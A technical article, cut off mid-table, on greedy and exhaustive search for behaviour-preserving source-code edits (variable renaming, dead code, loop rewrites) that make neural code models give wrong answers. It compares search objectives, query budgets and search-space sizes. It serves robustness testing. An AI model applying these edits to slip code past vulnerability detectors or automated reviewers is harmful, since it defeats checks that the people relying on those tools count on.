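# Greedy and exhaustive search for adversarial edits to source code

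## Code models, edits that preserve behaviour, and the search problem

A neural code model is a neural network that takes source code as input and returns a label, a summary, a translation or more code. Programmers use these models to flag likely vulnerabilities, find duplicated functions, write documentation and repair bugs. Many of them change their output when someone rewrites a program without changing what it does. In *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019) tested the model code2vec on a Java function that sorts an array. The model correctly named the function `sort`, with a probability of 98.54%. When they renamed the variable `array` to `ttypes`, the model named the function `contains`, with a probability of 99.97%.

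A semantics-preserving edit changes a program's source code without changing its behaviour. If such an edit turns a code model's right answer into a wrong one, the edited program is an adversarial example. An edit picked at random often has no effect on the model's answer, so testers search for edits that do, either by trying every allowed combination (exhaustive search) or by choosing and keeping one promising edit at a time (greedy search).

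Most of the research concerns small models, but recent work still finds the weakness. *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations* (2026) reports that four encoder models, which turn code into numerical representations for tasks such as classification, consistently performed worse under rewrites that preserve behaviour. There is less evidence for current large models. In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) rewrote whole repositories at random and then had AI agents built on models such as Claude Opus 4.5 fix bugs in them. The mean share of bugs fixed fell by at most 6.7 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant in 6 of 16 configurations. The edits were not chosen to cause failures, so these figures are a lower bound on the effect of adversarial edits.

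### What a model receives and returns

A neural code model computes numbers from a program's text without running it. The text is first cut into tokens (names, keywords, symbols) or parsed into a syntax tree. In a classification task, the model computes one probability for each label and predicts the label with the highest. A typical example is Java250, a collection of Java solutions to 250 programming-contest problems, where the model must identify which problem a file solves. In *Variable Renaming-Based Adversarial Test Generation for Code Model*, Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained CodeBERT, a small pre-trained model, on this task and measured an accuracy of 95.25%.

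In a generation task, such as code captioning (briefly describing what a function does), the model writes its output piece by piece, with a new probability distribution at each step. *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues, 2020) shows a Java function that the captioning model code2seq correctly named `indexOfTarget`. With logging statements added, the model returned `search` instead. That is not an absurd name for the function, and test results in generation tasks depend heavily on how the tester distinguishes a wrong answer from a different one.

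### A renaming, before and after

The Java function below returns the length of the longest unbroken run of a given value in an array.

```java
static int longestRun(int[] values, int target) {
    int best = 0;
    int run = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < values.length; i++) {
        run = (values[i] == target) ? run + 1 : 0;
        if (run > best) best = run;
    }
    return best;
}
```

Here is the same function with `best` renamed to `peak`:

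```java
static int longestRun(int[] values, int target) {
    int peak = 0;
    int run = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < values.length; i++) {
        run = (values[i] == target) ? run + 1 : 0;
        if (run > peak) peak = run;
    }
    return peak;
}
```

The Java compiler links each name to its declaration, after which a local variable's name does not affect the computation. All four occurrences changed together and nothing else in the function was named `peak`, so both versions compile to the same instructions, apart from optional debugging information. To a neural code model, however, `peak` and `best` are different tokens with different associations from training. Wen and colleagues give an example in which renaming `count` to `nil` in a contest program was enough to change the model's prediction of which problem the program solves, from "Shift only" to "*3 or /2".

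Mahmud and colleagues say two programs have "the same behaviour" only if, on every possible input, they return the same value or raise the same exception and produce the same externally observable effects. If one halts, the other must too.

### Edit types and the checks they need

Asgari, de Koning and colleagues (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models*, reviewed 45 studies and counted 121 different edits. Of these studies, 86.5% rename identifiers, 64.5% insert dead code and 58% change control flow. The table shows the main types of edit applied to `longestRun`.

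| Edit type | Example | What the tester must check |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming | `best` becomes `peak` | Every occurrence in scope changes and no other; the new name is legal and free |
| Dead code | Add `int spare = 0;` before the loop | The new code never runs or has no effect; the compiler accepts it |
| Equivalent control structure | The `for` loop becomes a `while` loop | Jumps out of the loop body still work; the loop variable does not clash with later code |
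| Reordering | Swap the declarations of `best` and `run` | Neither statement writes anything that the other reads or writes; their outside effects keep their order |

Renaming can change a program's behaviour without causing a compile error, even though it looks like the safest of these edits. If the function also read a field of its class called `peak`, renaming a local variable to `peak` would hide the field, and the function would still compile but compute something else. Two edits that are harmless separately can also conflict. Either `best` or `run` may become `peak`, but not both. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore force different variables to take different new names. A search that checks each candidate (one permitted replacement) only against the original program can still produce invalid combinations.

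Other edits can also stop a program compiling or change its behaviour. Java accepts a block under `if (false)` but rejects one under `while (false)` as unreachable. If a `for` loop is rewritten as a `while` loop with the update step at the end of the body, a `continue` skips that step and the loop may never end. Added print statements, which several studies use, fail the definition above if they run, because output is an observable effect. Yefet and colleagues left reordering out of their experiments because guaranteeing that it is safe takes deeper program analysis than renaming or adding an unused declaration.

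The usual last check is to run tests. Mahmud and colleagues applied each of their 14 edit types at every possible place in three Python projects, one type at a time, and ran the test suites, which had roughly 10,000 to 20,000 tests per project. No test changed its outcome, though they note that this proves nothing about behaviour the tests don't cover. Without such checks, edits often change behaviour. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, implemented 39 published edits that were supposed to preserve behaviour, inspected up to 20 edited functions for each, and found that 23 of the 39 changed it. This matters for any reported attack because the model's new answer may be correct if the edit changed what the program does.

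Some testers also require that the edited code look like something a person would write. *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (2023) describes such a check for 11 edit types, using cross-entropy (roughly, how improbable the text is under a language model) to measure naturalness.

### The formal problem

Write f(x) for the answer that the model f gives on program x, and y for the correct label. Δ(x) is the set of allowed edits of x. A member δ of that set is a complete recipe, such as "`best` becomes `peak` and `run` becomes `streak`", and δ(x) is the program that results. The notation goes back to Bielik and Vechev (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness for Code*, with small variations since. The problem is then:

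Given f(x) = y, find δ ∈ Δ(x) such that f(δ(x)) ≠ y.

A claim that a model is robust is meaningless without a stated Δ(x). For example, a model may withstand every renaming that draws from 30 similar names per variable, yet fail when a variable is given a less similar name.

The formula also assumes that y is still the right answer after the edit. This is safe when the task is to identify which problem a program solves. It is less safe for authorship attribution, another common test task, where the model must say who wrote the code and the choice of names is part of the evidence. Generation tasks seldom have a single correct y, so the tester needs a rule for what counts as wrong, such as a drop below some threshold in BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference text. The output f(x) must also be stable, but agents built on large models can succeed on one run and fail on the next with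 no edit at all. Mahmud and colleagues therefore ran theirs 20 times on each original repository and once on each of 20 edited ones before comparing rates.

### Any failure, the worst failure, the smallest failure

Robustness testers pursue different goals, and a result for one does not carry over to another.

The most modest goal is to find any failure, so the search stops at the first δ that makes the answer wrong. A targeted attack is stricter because the tester picks the wrong answer in advance, as Yefet and colleagues did with `contains`.

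Finding the worst failure means finding the δ with the highest loss, the number that training reduces and that grows as the right answer loses probability. Ramakrishnan and colleagues define their adversary as choosing, from all sequences of k edits, the one that maximises the loss. Bielik and Vechev use the same kind of maximum within the training procedure so that the model learns from its worst cases. High loss and a wrong answer usually go together, but in tasks with more than two labels, and only in those, a correct answer can have a higher loss than a wrong one. With five labels, for example, one edited program might leave the right label with probability 0.30 and each of the others with 0.175, so the answer is still right. Another might leave the right label with 0.40 and give a rival 0.45, so the answer is wrong although the loss is lower. A search for the highest loss would return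 the first program, on which the model is still correct.

A tester may instead want the failure with the fewest edits, because a single odd name is more likely to occur in practice than five. Yefet and colleagues observe that the "imperceptible" changes standard in work on images have no counterpart in code, where every change is visible, so they allow only one edit. Any success is then minimal. To show that a failure with three renamings is minimal, a tester must check that no single renaming or pair of renamings also causes a failure.

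Mahmud and colleagues measured the average damage from random edits, which differs from all of these, sometimes by a lot. In the 2020 experiments of Ramakrishnan and colleagues, code2seq scored 41.4 on F1, a measure of agreement between predicted and true names. Renaming a local variable at random lowered the score by 0.0 points, while using the model's gradients to choose the new name lowered it by 2.5.

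### What the tester can see

Access to gradients gives a tester the most information. Gradients indicate how the loss would respond to a change in each input token, so the tester can pick out a promising new name without running the model on every candidate. Computing them requires the weights of the model or of a similar one. Yefet and colleagues point out that an attacker can train an imitation on the original model's answers, build adversarial examples against the imitation and try them on the original.

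A tester who sees only the model's output probabilities has to run the model on each edited program, but can still learn from a failed edit. If the probability of the correct label drops from 0.95 to 0.80, the model's answer has not changed, but the edit has brought it closer to a wrong one. The searches that Wen and colleagues compare mostly use such changes to guide the choice of edits.

If a model returns only its final answer, a search cannot distinguish an edit that nearly made the model fail from one that left its confidence unchanged, so it has little basis for ranking its options. Asgari and colleagues note that many industrial large language models expose only final predictions or logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities. The literature uses "black-box" both for access to probabilities and for access to answers alone, so it is worth checking which one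 a paper means.

### Queries and attack success rate

A query is one run of the tested model on one edited program. Search effort is usually measured in queries, because running the model takes most of the time and, for a commercial model, most of the money.

The attack success rate is the share of inputs the model originally got right for which the search finds an adversarial example. CodeBERT reached an accuracy of only 63.98% on the vulnerability-detection data that Wen and colleagues used, so only about 1,750 of the 2,732 test functions count towards the rate. The rate depends on the search as much as on the model, so a low figure may mean that the model is robust or that the search is weak and has a small set of candidates. Asgari and colleagues found the metric under several names in the studies they reviewed, so figures from two papers can be compared only after checking how each defines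 it.

### Two searches and a running example

Exhaustive search evaluates every combination of candidates within stated limits. If it finishes without a failure, there is none within those limits.

Greedy search adds edits one at a time, choosing the one with the best immediate gain and not revising earlier choices. It needs far fewer queries than exhaustive search, but it can miss a combination of edits that look unpromising individually.

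The example for comparing them is the function `longestRun`, which has five renamable variables: `values`, `target`, `best`, `run` and `i`. All occurrences of a variable together form one edit site, a place where the tester may make a change. At each site, the tester can choose one of 30 candidate names or keep the original. The number 30 comes from one of Wen and colleagues' set-ups, in which they had a language model propose up to 60 names per variable and kept the 30 most similar to the original. For simplicity, the example assumes that the 150 candidates all differ from one another and from every name already visible in the function, so every combination is valid. Changing exactly one variable then gives 150 edited programs, and changing any number of them gives tens of millions.

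## Choosing what the search maximises

A search ranks edited programs by a number called the objective. The choice of objective is separate from the choice of search method, and both greedy and exhaustive search can use any objective described below. In *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs using Optimized Obfuscations*, Srikant, Liu and colleagues (2021) made this separation explicit by writing the attack as one optimisation problem, with a loss to minimise, at most k sites to edit and a token to choose for each. They then tried different procedures on it. One adjusted sites and tokens together and tended to get stuck at poor solutions, while another alternated between the two and did better.

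Greedy and exhaustive search do use the number differently. Write J(x′) for the objective's value on an edited program x′, with higher values better for the tester. If a greedy search passes through the programs x₀, x₁, …, xₖ, its total gain is:

J(xₖ) − J(x₀) = [J(x₁) − J(x₀)] + [J(x₂) − J(x₁)] + … + [J(xₖ) − J(xₖ₋₁)]

Greedy search maximises the gain from each edit, given the edits already in place. Exhaustive search maximises the final value, even if some edits along the way produce small or negative gains. *XOXO* (2025) describes a greedy attack on AI coding assistants that relies on the model's confidence falling steadily as edits that reduce it accumulate. Where this holds, small steps make progress towards a successful attack.

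The objective also differs from the success rule. The condition in the formal problem, f(δ(x)) ≠ y, determines whether an attack has succeeded, but it can't rank two edits that have both failed. On classifiers, the search in *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lowers the probability of the correct label and succeeds when another label has the highest probability.

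### Six objectives on one example

Suppose a classifier labels functions by topic as arrays, strings or graphs, and the correct label for `longestRun` is arrays. On the original program, the model gives these topics probabilities of (0.70, 0.20, 0.10). Edit A changes them to (0.40, 0.35, 0.25), and edit B changes them to (0.05, 0.93, 0.02). The model still answers "arrays" after A but switches to "strings" after B.

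In the table, p is the model's output distribution on the original program, and q is its output distribution on the edited one. The correct label is y, and t is a wrong label the tester picked as a target. Logarithms are natural, so entropy is measured in nats.

| Objective | Formula | Original | Edit A | Edit B | Chosen edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label's probability (lower it) | q(y) | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.05 | B |
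| Cross-entropy loss (raise it) | −ln q(y) | 0.36 | 0.92 | 3.00 | B |
| Margin over the best rival (lower it) | q(y) − max q(j), j ≠ y | 0.50 | 0.05 | −0.88 | B |
| Target's probability, t = strings (raise it) | q(t) | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.93 | B |
| Target's probability, t = graphs (raise it) | q(t) | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.02 | A |
| Entropy (raise it) | −Σ q(j) ln q(j) | 0.80 | 1.08 | 0.30 | A |
| Output shift, as KL divergence (raise it) | Σ p(j) ln [p(j) / q(j)] | 0 | 0.19 | 1.70 | B |

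Minimising the true label's probability and maximising the cross-entropy loss rank the edited versions of one program in the same order, because the logarithm preserves order. The rankings can differ when a tester adds up several predictions. Halving a probability adds 0.69 to the loss whether it falls from 0.80 to 0.40 or from 0.02 to 0.01, but the probability falls by 0.40 in the first case and by 0.01 in the second.

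The margin is negative exactly when the model gives some wrong label a higher probability than the right one. In the five-label example of the previous section, the program that fools the model has a margin of −0.05, while the one with the higher loss has a margin of 0.125, so minimising the margin finds the failure and maximising the loss misses it. If the smallest margin found by an exhaustive search is positive, no program within the search's limits fools the model. The highest loss proves this only if it is below ln 2, or 0.69, because the right label then has more than half of the probability on every program searched. With n labels, a highest loss above ln n means that the model failed on that program, and one between ln 2 and ln n does not show whether any program fooled it. Srikant and colleagues used cross-entropy but named the Carlini–Wagner losses, margin-based objectives from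 work on images, as alternatives.

Yefet and colleagues' untargeted attack raises the loss of the correct label, while their targeted attack lowers the loss of the label they want. The choice of target can change which edit looks best. With "graphs" as the target, edit A scores better than edit B, although neither makes the model answer "graphs".

Entropy measures how evenly the model divides its probability among the labels. It is zero when one label has all the probability and, with three labels, reaches at most ln 3, or 1.10 nats. Edit A comes close to this maximum. Edit B has lower entropy than the original program because the model now concentrates its probability on one label, and entropy does not depend on whether that label is correct. A search that maximises entropy would therefore rank B, the only adversarial example here, below the unedited program.

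"Variance" is an even less reliable name for spread, because the variance of the three probabilities around their mean of one third is lowest when the distribution is most even. It is 0.069 for the original, 0.004 for A and 0.178 for B. Maximising it selects B, but a confidently correct output of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) would score higher, at 0.209.

Output shift measures how far the distribution has moved from the original, in any direction. The same confidently correct output, B, has a KL divergence of 0.59 from the original, about three times that of A, although the model has only become surer of the right answer. The order of the two distributions also matters. With p and q swapped, A scores 0.20 and B scores 1.27. Output shift is attractive because its formula contains no correct label. Asgari and colleagues describe metamorphic testing, which compares a model's outputs on a program and its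 rewritten version, as a way to test without known answers. KL divergence expresses that comparison as a number that a search can maximise.

One renaming can have both kinds of effect. Bielik and Vechev describe a model that predicts the type of each expression in a short JavaScript function. When they renamed the parameter `hex` to `color`, the predicted type of a call to `substring` changed from string to boolean, with a confidence of 0.9 both times. Two other predictions stayed correct, but their confidence fell from 1.0 to 0.6 and 0.4. The wrong prediction for `substring` contributes most to a rise in loss, while the two less confident predictions contribute most to a rise in spread.

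Some models may also decline to answer. Bielik and Vechev trained theirs to abstain when uncertain and count abstention as robust behaviour, so an edit that only makes the model unsure may achieve nothing. In its simplest form, their training loss is −ln [q(y) + q(abstain)], which rises only if the combined probability of the correct label and abstention falls.

### Where spread is useful

A literature search found no attack on a code model that maximises entropy or variance, though it did not cover every method in full. For now, spread is an option to analyse rather than an established objective. Two papers use entropy for related purposes. *Uncertainty-Guided Chain-of-Thought for Code Generation with LLMs* (2025) measures the entropy of a code-writing model's predictions before the next line and treats a value above a threshold as a sign that the model is unsure. *Chatter Attack* (2026),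 which concerns general language models, includes entropy as one term in a loss designed to keep a reasoning model in self-doubt.

A tester of code models could use spread to find inputs the model is uncertain about. Edit A is a harmless rewrite that brings the model close to guessing, though it is not an adversarial example and doesn't add to the attack success rate. A team might send such programs to a human reviewer or add them to the training data.

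Maximising spread could also be a first step towards a decision boundary, the set of inputs at which two labels tie for the highest probability. With two labels, as in vulnerability detection, entropy peaks at the tie, at 0.69 nats, and falls equally on both sides, so (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) both have an entropy of 0.33. A search that maximised only entropy would move towards the boundary but gain nothing by crossing it, so the tester would then have to switch to the margin or the loss. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) suggests a similar two-stage scheme for general language models, after finding that an entropy objective made faster progress in the first steps.

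If a model draws its answer at random from q instead of returning the most probable label, its error rate is 1 − q(y). Spread does cause errors in this case, since 60% of draws are wrong after edit A, compared with 30% on the original. But a tester can minimise q(y) directly, and edit B is still the better choice because it makes 95% of draws wrong.

### Variation across equivalent programs

A model can have high spread on one program and still return the same output for every equivalent program. For example, it might return (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) for every version of `longestRun`.

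To measure variation, take the model's output distributions q₁, …, qₙ on n equivalent programs, and let m be their average. One measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is:

V = H(m) − [H(q₁) + … + H(qₙ)] / n

Here H is the entropy from the table. Subtracting the average entropy removes the uncertainty within each output and leaves the disagreement between them. V is zero when all the outputs are identical. It is 0.05 nats for the original and edit A, and 0.31 nats for the original and edit B. A search that maximises variation would therefore choose B over A, although maximising spread would give the opposite result. Robustness tests are about variation, so the "output uncertainty" reported in a paper may be a different quantity.

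### Objectives for generated text and code

When a model writes a summary or a program, the tester has no short list of labels to compare. If the token probabilities are visible, the loss still carries over. For a reference text with tokens s₁, …, s_T, it is:

−Σ ln q(s_t | s₁, …, s_{t−1}), added up over t = 1, …, T

Output shift is the sum of KL divergences, one per output position. *Large Language Models for Code* (2023) uses such a sum as a training penalty to keep a security-tuned code model close to the original model. At each position, both distributions must be conditioned on the same preceding output tokens. Otherwise, the sum compares continuations of different texts.

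Testers who see only the finished text usually score that. The common choice for summaries is BLEU-4:

BLEU-4 = b × (P₁ × P₂ × P₃ × P₄)^(1/4)

Pₙ is the share of n-word sequences in the model's text that also occur in the reference, and b penalises texts that are too short. The BLEU loss of an edit is the score before it minus the score after it. Duan and colleagues minimise BLEU-4 directly. They count an attack as successful only when the score reaches 0, and attack only functions whose original summaries scored above 0. Du, Wen and colleagues (2023) use the same success criterion in *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* and note that earlier work measured the drop in BLEU instead.

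A correct summary can have a BLEU-4 score of zero. Suppose the reference for `longestRun` is "returns the length of the longest run" and the model now writes "computes how long the longest run is". The two share no four-word sequence, so P₄ is 0, and so is BLEU-4 unless the implementation smooths zero counts. Even on unedited programs, the three models that Duan and colleagues attacked scored only between 18.75 and 20.40 out of 100. Someone should read a sample of the summaries counted as failures before accepting a success rate based on BLEU.

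For generated code, such as a translation or a repair, a better measure of behaviour is the share of failed tests:

F(x′) = failed tests / all tests, for the code that the model writes when given x′

These tests run on the model's output and are separate from the tests that check whether the edited input still behaves like the original. Unlike BLEU, F does not penalise a correct program for being worded differently. But F is coarse, because 20 tests allow only 21 possible values, and code with one missing semicolon fails all 20, as code with a completely wrong algorithm might. A tester who can see token probabilities could have the search maximise the reference loss and use failed tests to decide whether an edit succeeded.

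Many code-writing models also give different outputs on different runs. *Trust Me, I Know This Function* (2025) attacks language models that analyse code. Its objective combines expected success over repeated calls with a penalty for how conspicuous the edit is, and a constraint requires the edited program to run exactly as before.

Averaging over only a few calls can mislead a search that picks the best of many candidates. Suppose that none of the 150 single renamings of `longestRun` has any effect, and the model fails on 10% of runs regardless. With five runs per renaming, there is about a 72% chance that the model fails three or more times on at least one of them. In that case, the search would select such a renaming and report a failure rate of at least 60%. To catch these flukes, the tester has to run the selected program again and calculate its failure rate from the new runs alone.

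### Flat objectives

An objective is flat where the available edits don't change its value. BLEU and the number of failed tests are often flat because they change only when the model's output changes. Probabilities can be flat too, for instance when an interface rounds them to two decimals and returns 1.00 for every candidate.

Exhaustive search can cope with this because it still tries every combination, so it will find one that makes the model fail if any does. Greedy search, however, has no basis for choosing its first step. In the running example, all 150 first steps tie, so the search either takes whichever came first or, if its rule is to stop when nothing improves, ends without making an edit.

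The simplest remedy is to maximise a finer-grained measure, such as log-probabilities instead of rounded probabilities, or the reference loss instead of BLEU. Srikant and colleagues used randomised smoothing, which replaces the loss at a point with its average over random nearby points. The averaged loss can have a slope where the individual values looked flat or jagged.

### Models that return only an answer

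Without probabilities, the most direct objective is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so it stays at 0 until the attack succeeds. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) describes this problem for text classifiers. To avoid it, the attack first finds an altered text that the model gets wrong, then makes that text as similar to the original as possible while keeping the answer wrong. On `longestRun`, a tester could rename all five variables at random until the model fails, then restore the original names one by one. The search then minimises the number of remaining edits, which the tester can count without querying the model.

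A tester can also build a substitute score. In work on images, *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) adds random noise to a candidate many times and averages how highly the model ranks the target label. For code, a tester could apply, say, 20 more random renamings to each candidate and count the wrong answers. The first greedy step for `longestRun` would then take 3,000 queries instead of 150.

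Taking the scores from another model takes fewer resources. *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* (2024) describes DIP, an attack that inserts dead code. DIP uses a surrogate model with accessible weights to find the insertion sites that matter, and queries the target model only for its label. The survey cites 13 works on attacks that use the target's scores and only this one on attacks limited to labels. So as of 2024, there was little evidence on how well guided search works against code models that return only a label.

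### Stopping at the first success

Many attacks stop as soon as the model gives a wrong answer, which changes what they optimise. Duan and colleagues test for success inside the loop over candidates, so their search returns the first program that the model gets wrong, without comparing it with the remaining candidates. Suppose edit D gives (0.45, 0.50, 0.05) and comes before B in the list. The search returns D, with a loss of 0.80, and never evaluates B, with a loss of 3.00. D even has a lower loss than A, which leaves the answer correct. The objective affected only how the search reached D. In an exhaustive search that stops early and tries combinations in a fixed order, the objective has no effect on the result.

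Early stopping is sensible for a tester who wants any failure, because it saves queries without lowering the attack success rate. But the program it returns is not the worst case, and the model's confidence on such programs depends partly on the order in which the search tried candidates.

To find the worst case, a search must continue after its first success. *Auto-SPT* (2025) does this against a clone detector, a model that scores how likely two programs are to be copies of each other. Its search runs for a preset number of rounds and returns the rewritten program with the lowest score. Bielik and Vechev's search can either try to raise the loss for a fixed number of steps or stop at the first adversarial example. A tester who maximises the loss should also save every failure found on the way, because the model may still be correct on the program with the highest loss.

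## Searching every combination

The main advantage of exhaustive search is that when it finishes without finding a failure, no combination of the edits it covers can cause one. But the number of combinations multiplies with every variable, so testers have used exhaustive search mainly on small sets of edits or as one part of a larger method.

### The procedure

The tester first chooses the edit sites and lists the candidates for each one. In `longestRun`, the sites are five variables, and each has 30 candidate new names.

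The search then builds every combination of candidates and discards the invalid ones. Some combinations are valid even though one of their renamings is invalid by itself. Suppose the candidates for `best` included the name `run`. Making only that change would declare `run` twice, and the function would not compile, but the change is valid if `run` becomes `best` at the same time. Exhaustive search tries this swap directly, whereas a search that changes one name at a time would first have to produce a program that does not compile.

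Different recipes can also produce the same program. Converting the `for` loop and then swapping two declarations gives the same text as swapping first and converting afterwards, and reversing a comparison twice restores the original. The search can store a hash (a short fingerprint) of each program and skip any it has already seen. Comparing the model's input instead catches more duplicates. For example, if the model reads only the first 512 tokens of a file, two versions that differ only after that point give it the same input.

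Finally, the search runs the model on the remaining programs. It either tries them all and keeps the one with the best objective value, or stops at the first one that fools the model. Stopping early can save nearly all of the queries. If m of N programs fool the model and the search tries them in random order, it finds the first after (N + 1) / (m + 1) queries on average. If 1% of programs fool the model, that is about 100 queries, however large N is. The search needs close to N queries only when such programs are very rare or absent.

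### The size of the space

At each site, the search can use any of the candidates or leave the original in place. The choices at different sites are independent, so their numbers multiply. With m sites and c₁, …, cₘ candidates, the number of programs is:

N = (c₁ + 1) × (c₂ + 1) × … × (cₘ + 1)

For `longestRun`, this gives 31⁵ = 28,629,151 programs, including the unedited one. At 1,000 queries a second, the search takes about eight hours. That speed is high for the older models. Ramakrishnan and colleagues needed about an hour to evaluate code2seq on 200,000 programs, or about 56 a second, and at that rate the search would take six days. A function with ten variables has about 8.2 × 10¹⁴ versions, which would take 26,000 years to search even at 1,000 queries a second.

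Other edit types multiply the total again. Allowing the `for` loop to become a `while` loop doubles it, and allowing the search to insert one of 20 dead-code snippets, or none, at a fixed place multiplies it by 21.

Name collisions reduce the total, but not by enough to matter. If the same 30 new names were available for all five variables, ruling out duplicates would leave 20,641,771 valid programs, 28% fewer than the formula gives.

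Limiting each variable to a list of 30 names already restricts the search severely. Ramakrishnan and colleagues estimate that n function arguments can be renamed in roughly the vocabulary size to the power n ways. With their models' input vocabulary of 15,000 entries, five variables would have about 7.6 × 10²⁰ versions. Yefet and colleagues rejected exhaustive search because trying so many combinations would take too much computation, and they followed gradients instead. In 2026, Duan and colleagues still search for names greedily.

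### Limiting the number of edits

A tester can make the search affordable by limiting how many sites may change at once. With m sites, c candidates at each and at most r changes, the number of programs is:

N(r) = Σ C(m, j) × cʲ, added up over j = 0, …, r

C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the m sites. With at most two renamings, `longestRun` has 1 + 150 + 9,000 = 9,151 versions. These are the original, 150 versions with one variable renamed, and 9,000 with two renamed, since there are 10 pairs of variables and 30 × 30 combinations of names for each pair.

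| Most renamings allowed | Programs, 5 variables | Time at 1,000 a second | Programs, 10 variables | Time at 1,000 a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 151 | 0.2 seconds | 301 | 0.3 seconds |
| 2 | 9,151 | 9 seconds | 40,801 | 41 seconds |
| 3 | 279,151 | 5 minutes | 3,280,801 | 55 minutes |
| 4 | 4,329,151 | 1.2 hours | 173,380,801 | 2 days |
| 5 | 28,629,151 | 8 hours | 6,296,980,801 | 73 days |
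| 10 | – | – | 8.2 × 10¹⁴ | 26,000 years |

About 85% of the programs in the full search of `longestRun` have all five variables renamed, so a tester who cares mostly about small edits spends most of the eight hours on programs of little interest. For a test set of 1,750 functions the size of `longestRun`, the full search would take about 580 days, while the search with at most two renamings would take about four and a half hours.

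Shortening the lists of names also reduces the number of programs to test. With five names per variable, all combinations come to 6⁵ = 7,776 programs, slightly fewer than the 9,151 above. This search includes programs with every variable renamed but tries few names, while the earlier one tries all 30 names but never changes more than two variables. Which is better depends on whether the tester expects failures to come from a few unusual names or from many changes acting together.

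### What a completed search proves

If the search has run the model on all 28,629,151 versions of `longestRun` and every answer was right, then no choice of names from the five lists makes this model fail on this function. This conclusion requires that the model always give the same answer to the same input and that the validity check discarded no valid program. It does not depend on the objective, on gradients or on how the renamings interact.

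The proof covers only the edits on the list. A 31st name for `best` might still make the model fail, and so might dead code or a rewritten loop. If the search allowed at most two renamings, three could still cause a failure. The result also applies only to `longestRun`, so a tester has to finish a search for every function in a test set before making a claim about the set.

A search that tries every combination also finds the highest value the objective can reach within the limits. On small spaces, a tester can use this value to measure how far short a search that tries fewer combinations falls.

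### When time runs out

If a time limit ends the search, the guarantee no longer holds, because the model could fail on any of the untested programs. A single failure found before the limit still shows that the model is not robust.

How much a partial search reveals depends on the order in which it tests programs. Suppose the search of `longestRun` stops after an hour, having tested 3.6 million programs, or about 13% of the total, without finding a failure. If it uses simple nested loops with `values` in the outermost one, it tests 923,521 programs before it moves on to the next name for `values`, so it would not have tried 27 of that variable's 30 new names.

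Random order spreads the tests evenly across the space, so a partial search can limit how many programs are likely to fool the model. If only one of the 28.6 million programs does, the search has an 87% chance of missing it in the first hour. If 23 do, the chance of missing them all is just under 5%. If the first hour finds none, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than 23 programs fool the model. This is reassuring about random renamings, but much less so about an adversary who needs only one.

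For most purposes, it is best to search in order of the number of edits, trying every single renaming, then every pair, and so on. After an hour, this search has checked every program with up to three renamings and some of those with four. If it has found no failure, the tester has proved that none exists with up to three renamings from the lists. The first failure the search finds also has the fewest renamings of any within the lists.

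A search that skips programs on a guess, like one that runs out of time, can't rule out failures among the programs it didn't test. For example, if it drops every name that made no difference individually, it can miss a failure that combines two of those names. Programs whose queries returned an error also remain untested unless someone reruns them.

### Enumeration combined with gradients

Ramakrishnan and colleagues gave the name "k-adversary" to their search for the most damaging sequence of k edits. In their 2020 experiments, it could use eight types of transformation:

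- adding dead code or a print statement
- renaming a local variable, a parameter or a field
- replacing `true` or `false` with an equivalent expression
- unrolling one step of a `while` loop
- wrapping the function in a try-catch block

Finding the exact maximum is PSPACE-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The proof encodes a known hard problem about finite automata (simple machines that read a string letter by letter) as a program. Each variable holds the current state of one automaton, and each transformation feeds the same letter to all of them. The loss is 1 only if every automaton ends in an accepting state. This result applies to the general definition, which allows very long sequences of transformations, including ones that rewrite the values a program assigns. Plain renaming is easier in theory, because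 a proposed set of names can be checked by running the model once, but a full vocabulary still gives far too many combinations to enumerate.

Their method therefore divides the search into two parts. It enumerates the sequences of transformation types and uses gradients to choose the details. For each sequence, it works as follows:

1. Apply the transformations without choosing any names or strings. The result is a "sketch", a program with holes. For `longestRun`, renaming a local variable and adding dead code might leave one hole wherever `best` stood and another in `if (false) { int ___ = 0; }`.
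2. Put a placeholder token in each hole, run the model and compute how the loss would respond to each possible token there. If a hole occurs several times, average the gradients over its occurrences.
3. Take one step in the direction that raises the loss and fill each hole with the token that then has the highest value, using different tokens for different holes.
4. Run the completed program, and keep it if its loss is the highest so far.

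One gradient computation thus replaces up to 15,000 trials per hole, but it only estimates which token is worst. The search doesn't try every site either. The transformation that renames a local variable picks one at random, so on `longestRun` it would rename `best`, `run` or `i` and never try the other two. With k = 1, the search covers all eight transformation types but tries only one random site and one estimated token for each, so a failed attack doesn't prove that the model is robust, even to a single edit.

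With k = 5, there are 8⁵ = 32,768 sequences, which was also too many to enumerate, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues tried ten random ones. For code2seq and a test set of 20,000 functions, building the sketches took 10 minutes, filling the holes 120 and the final evaluation 60. At that rate, all 32,768 sequences would have taken about 14 months. Removing duplicates would help only where order makes no difference, and order can matter. For example, a print statement added before the try-catch wrapper ends up inside it, while one added afterwards ends up outside. If order never mattered, 792 sequences would remain.

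The table gives F1 scores for predicting Java function names on the java-small dataset. Seq2seq is a recurrent network that takes code as input in the form of a series of word fragments, while code2seq takes paths through the syntax tree. "Random" and "gradient" describe how the attack filled the holes.

| Attack | seq2seq, normal training | seq2seq, adversarial training | code2seq, normal training | code2seq, adversarial training |
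|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8 | 40.7 | 41.4 | 43.6 |
| 1 transformation, random | 29.5 | 34.8 | 29.5 | 33.5 |
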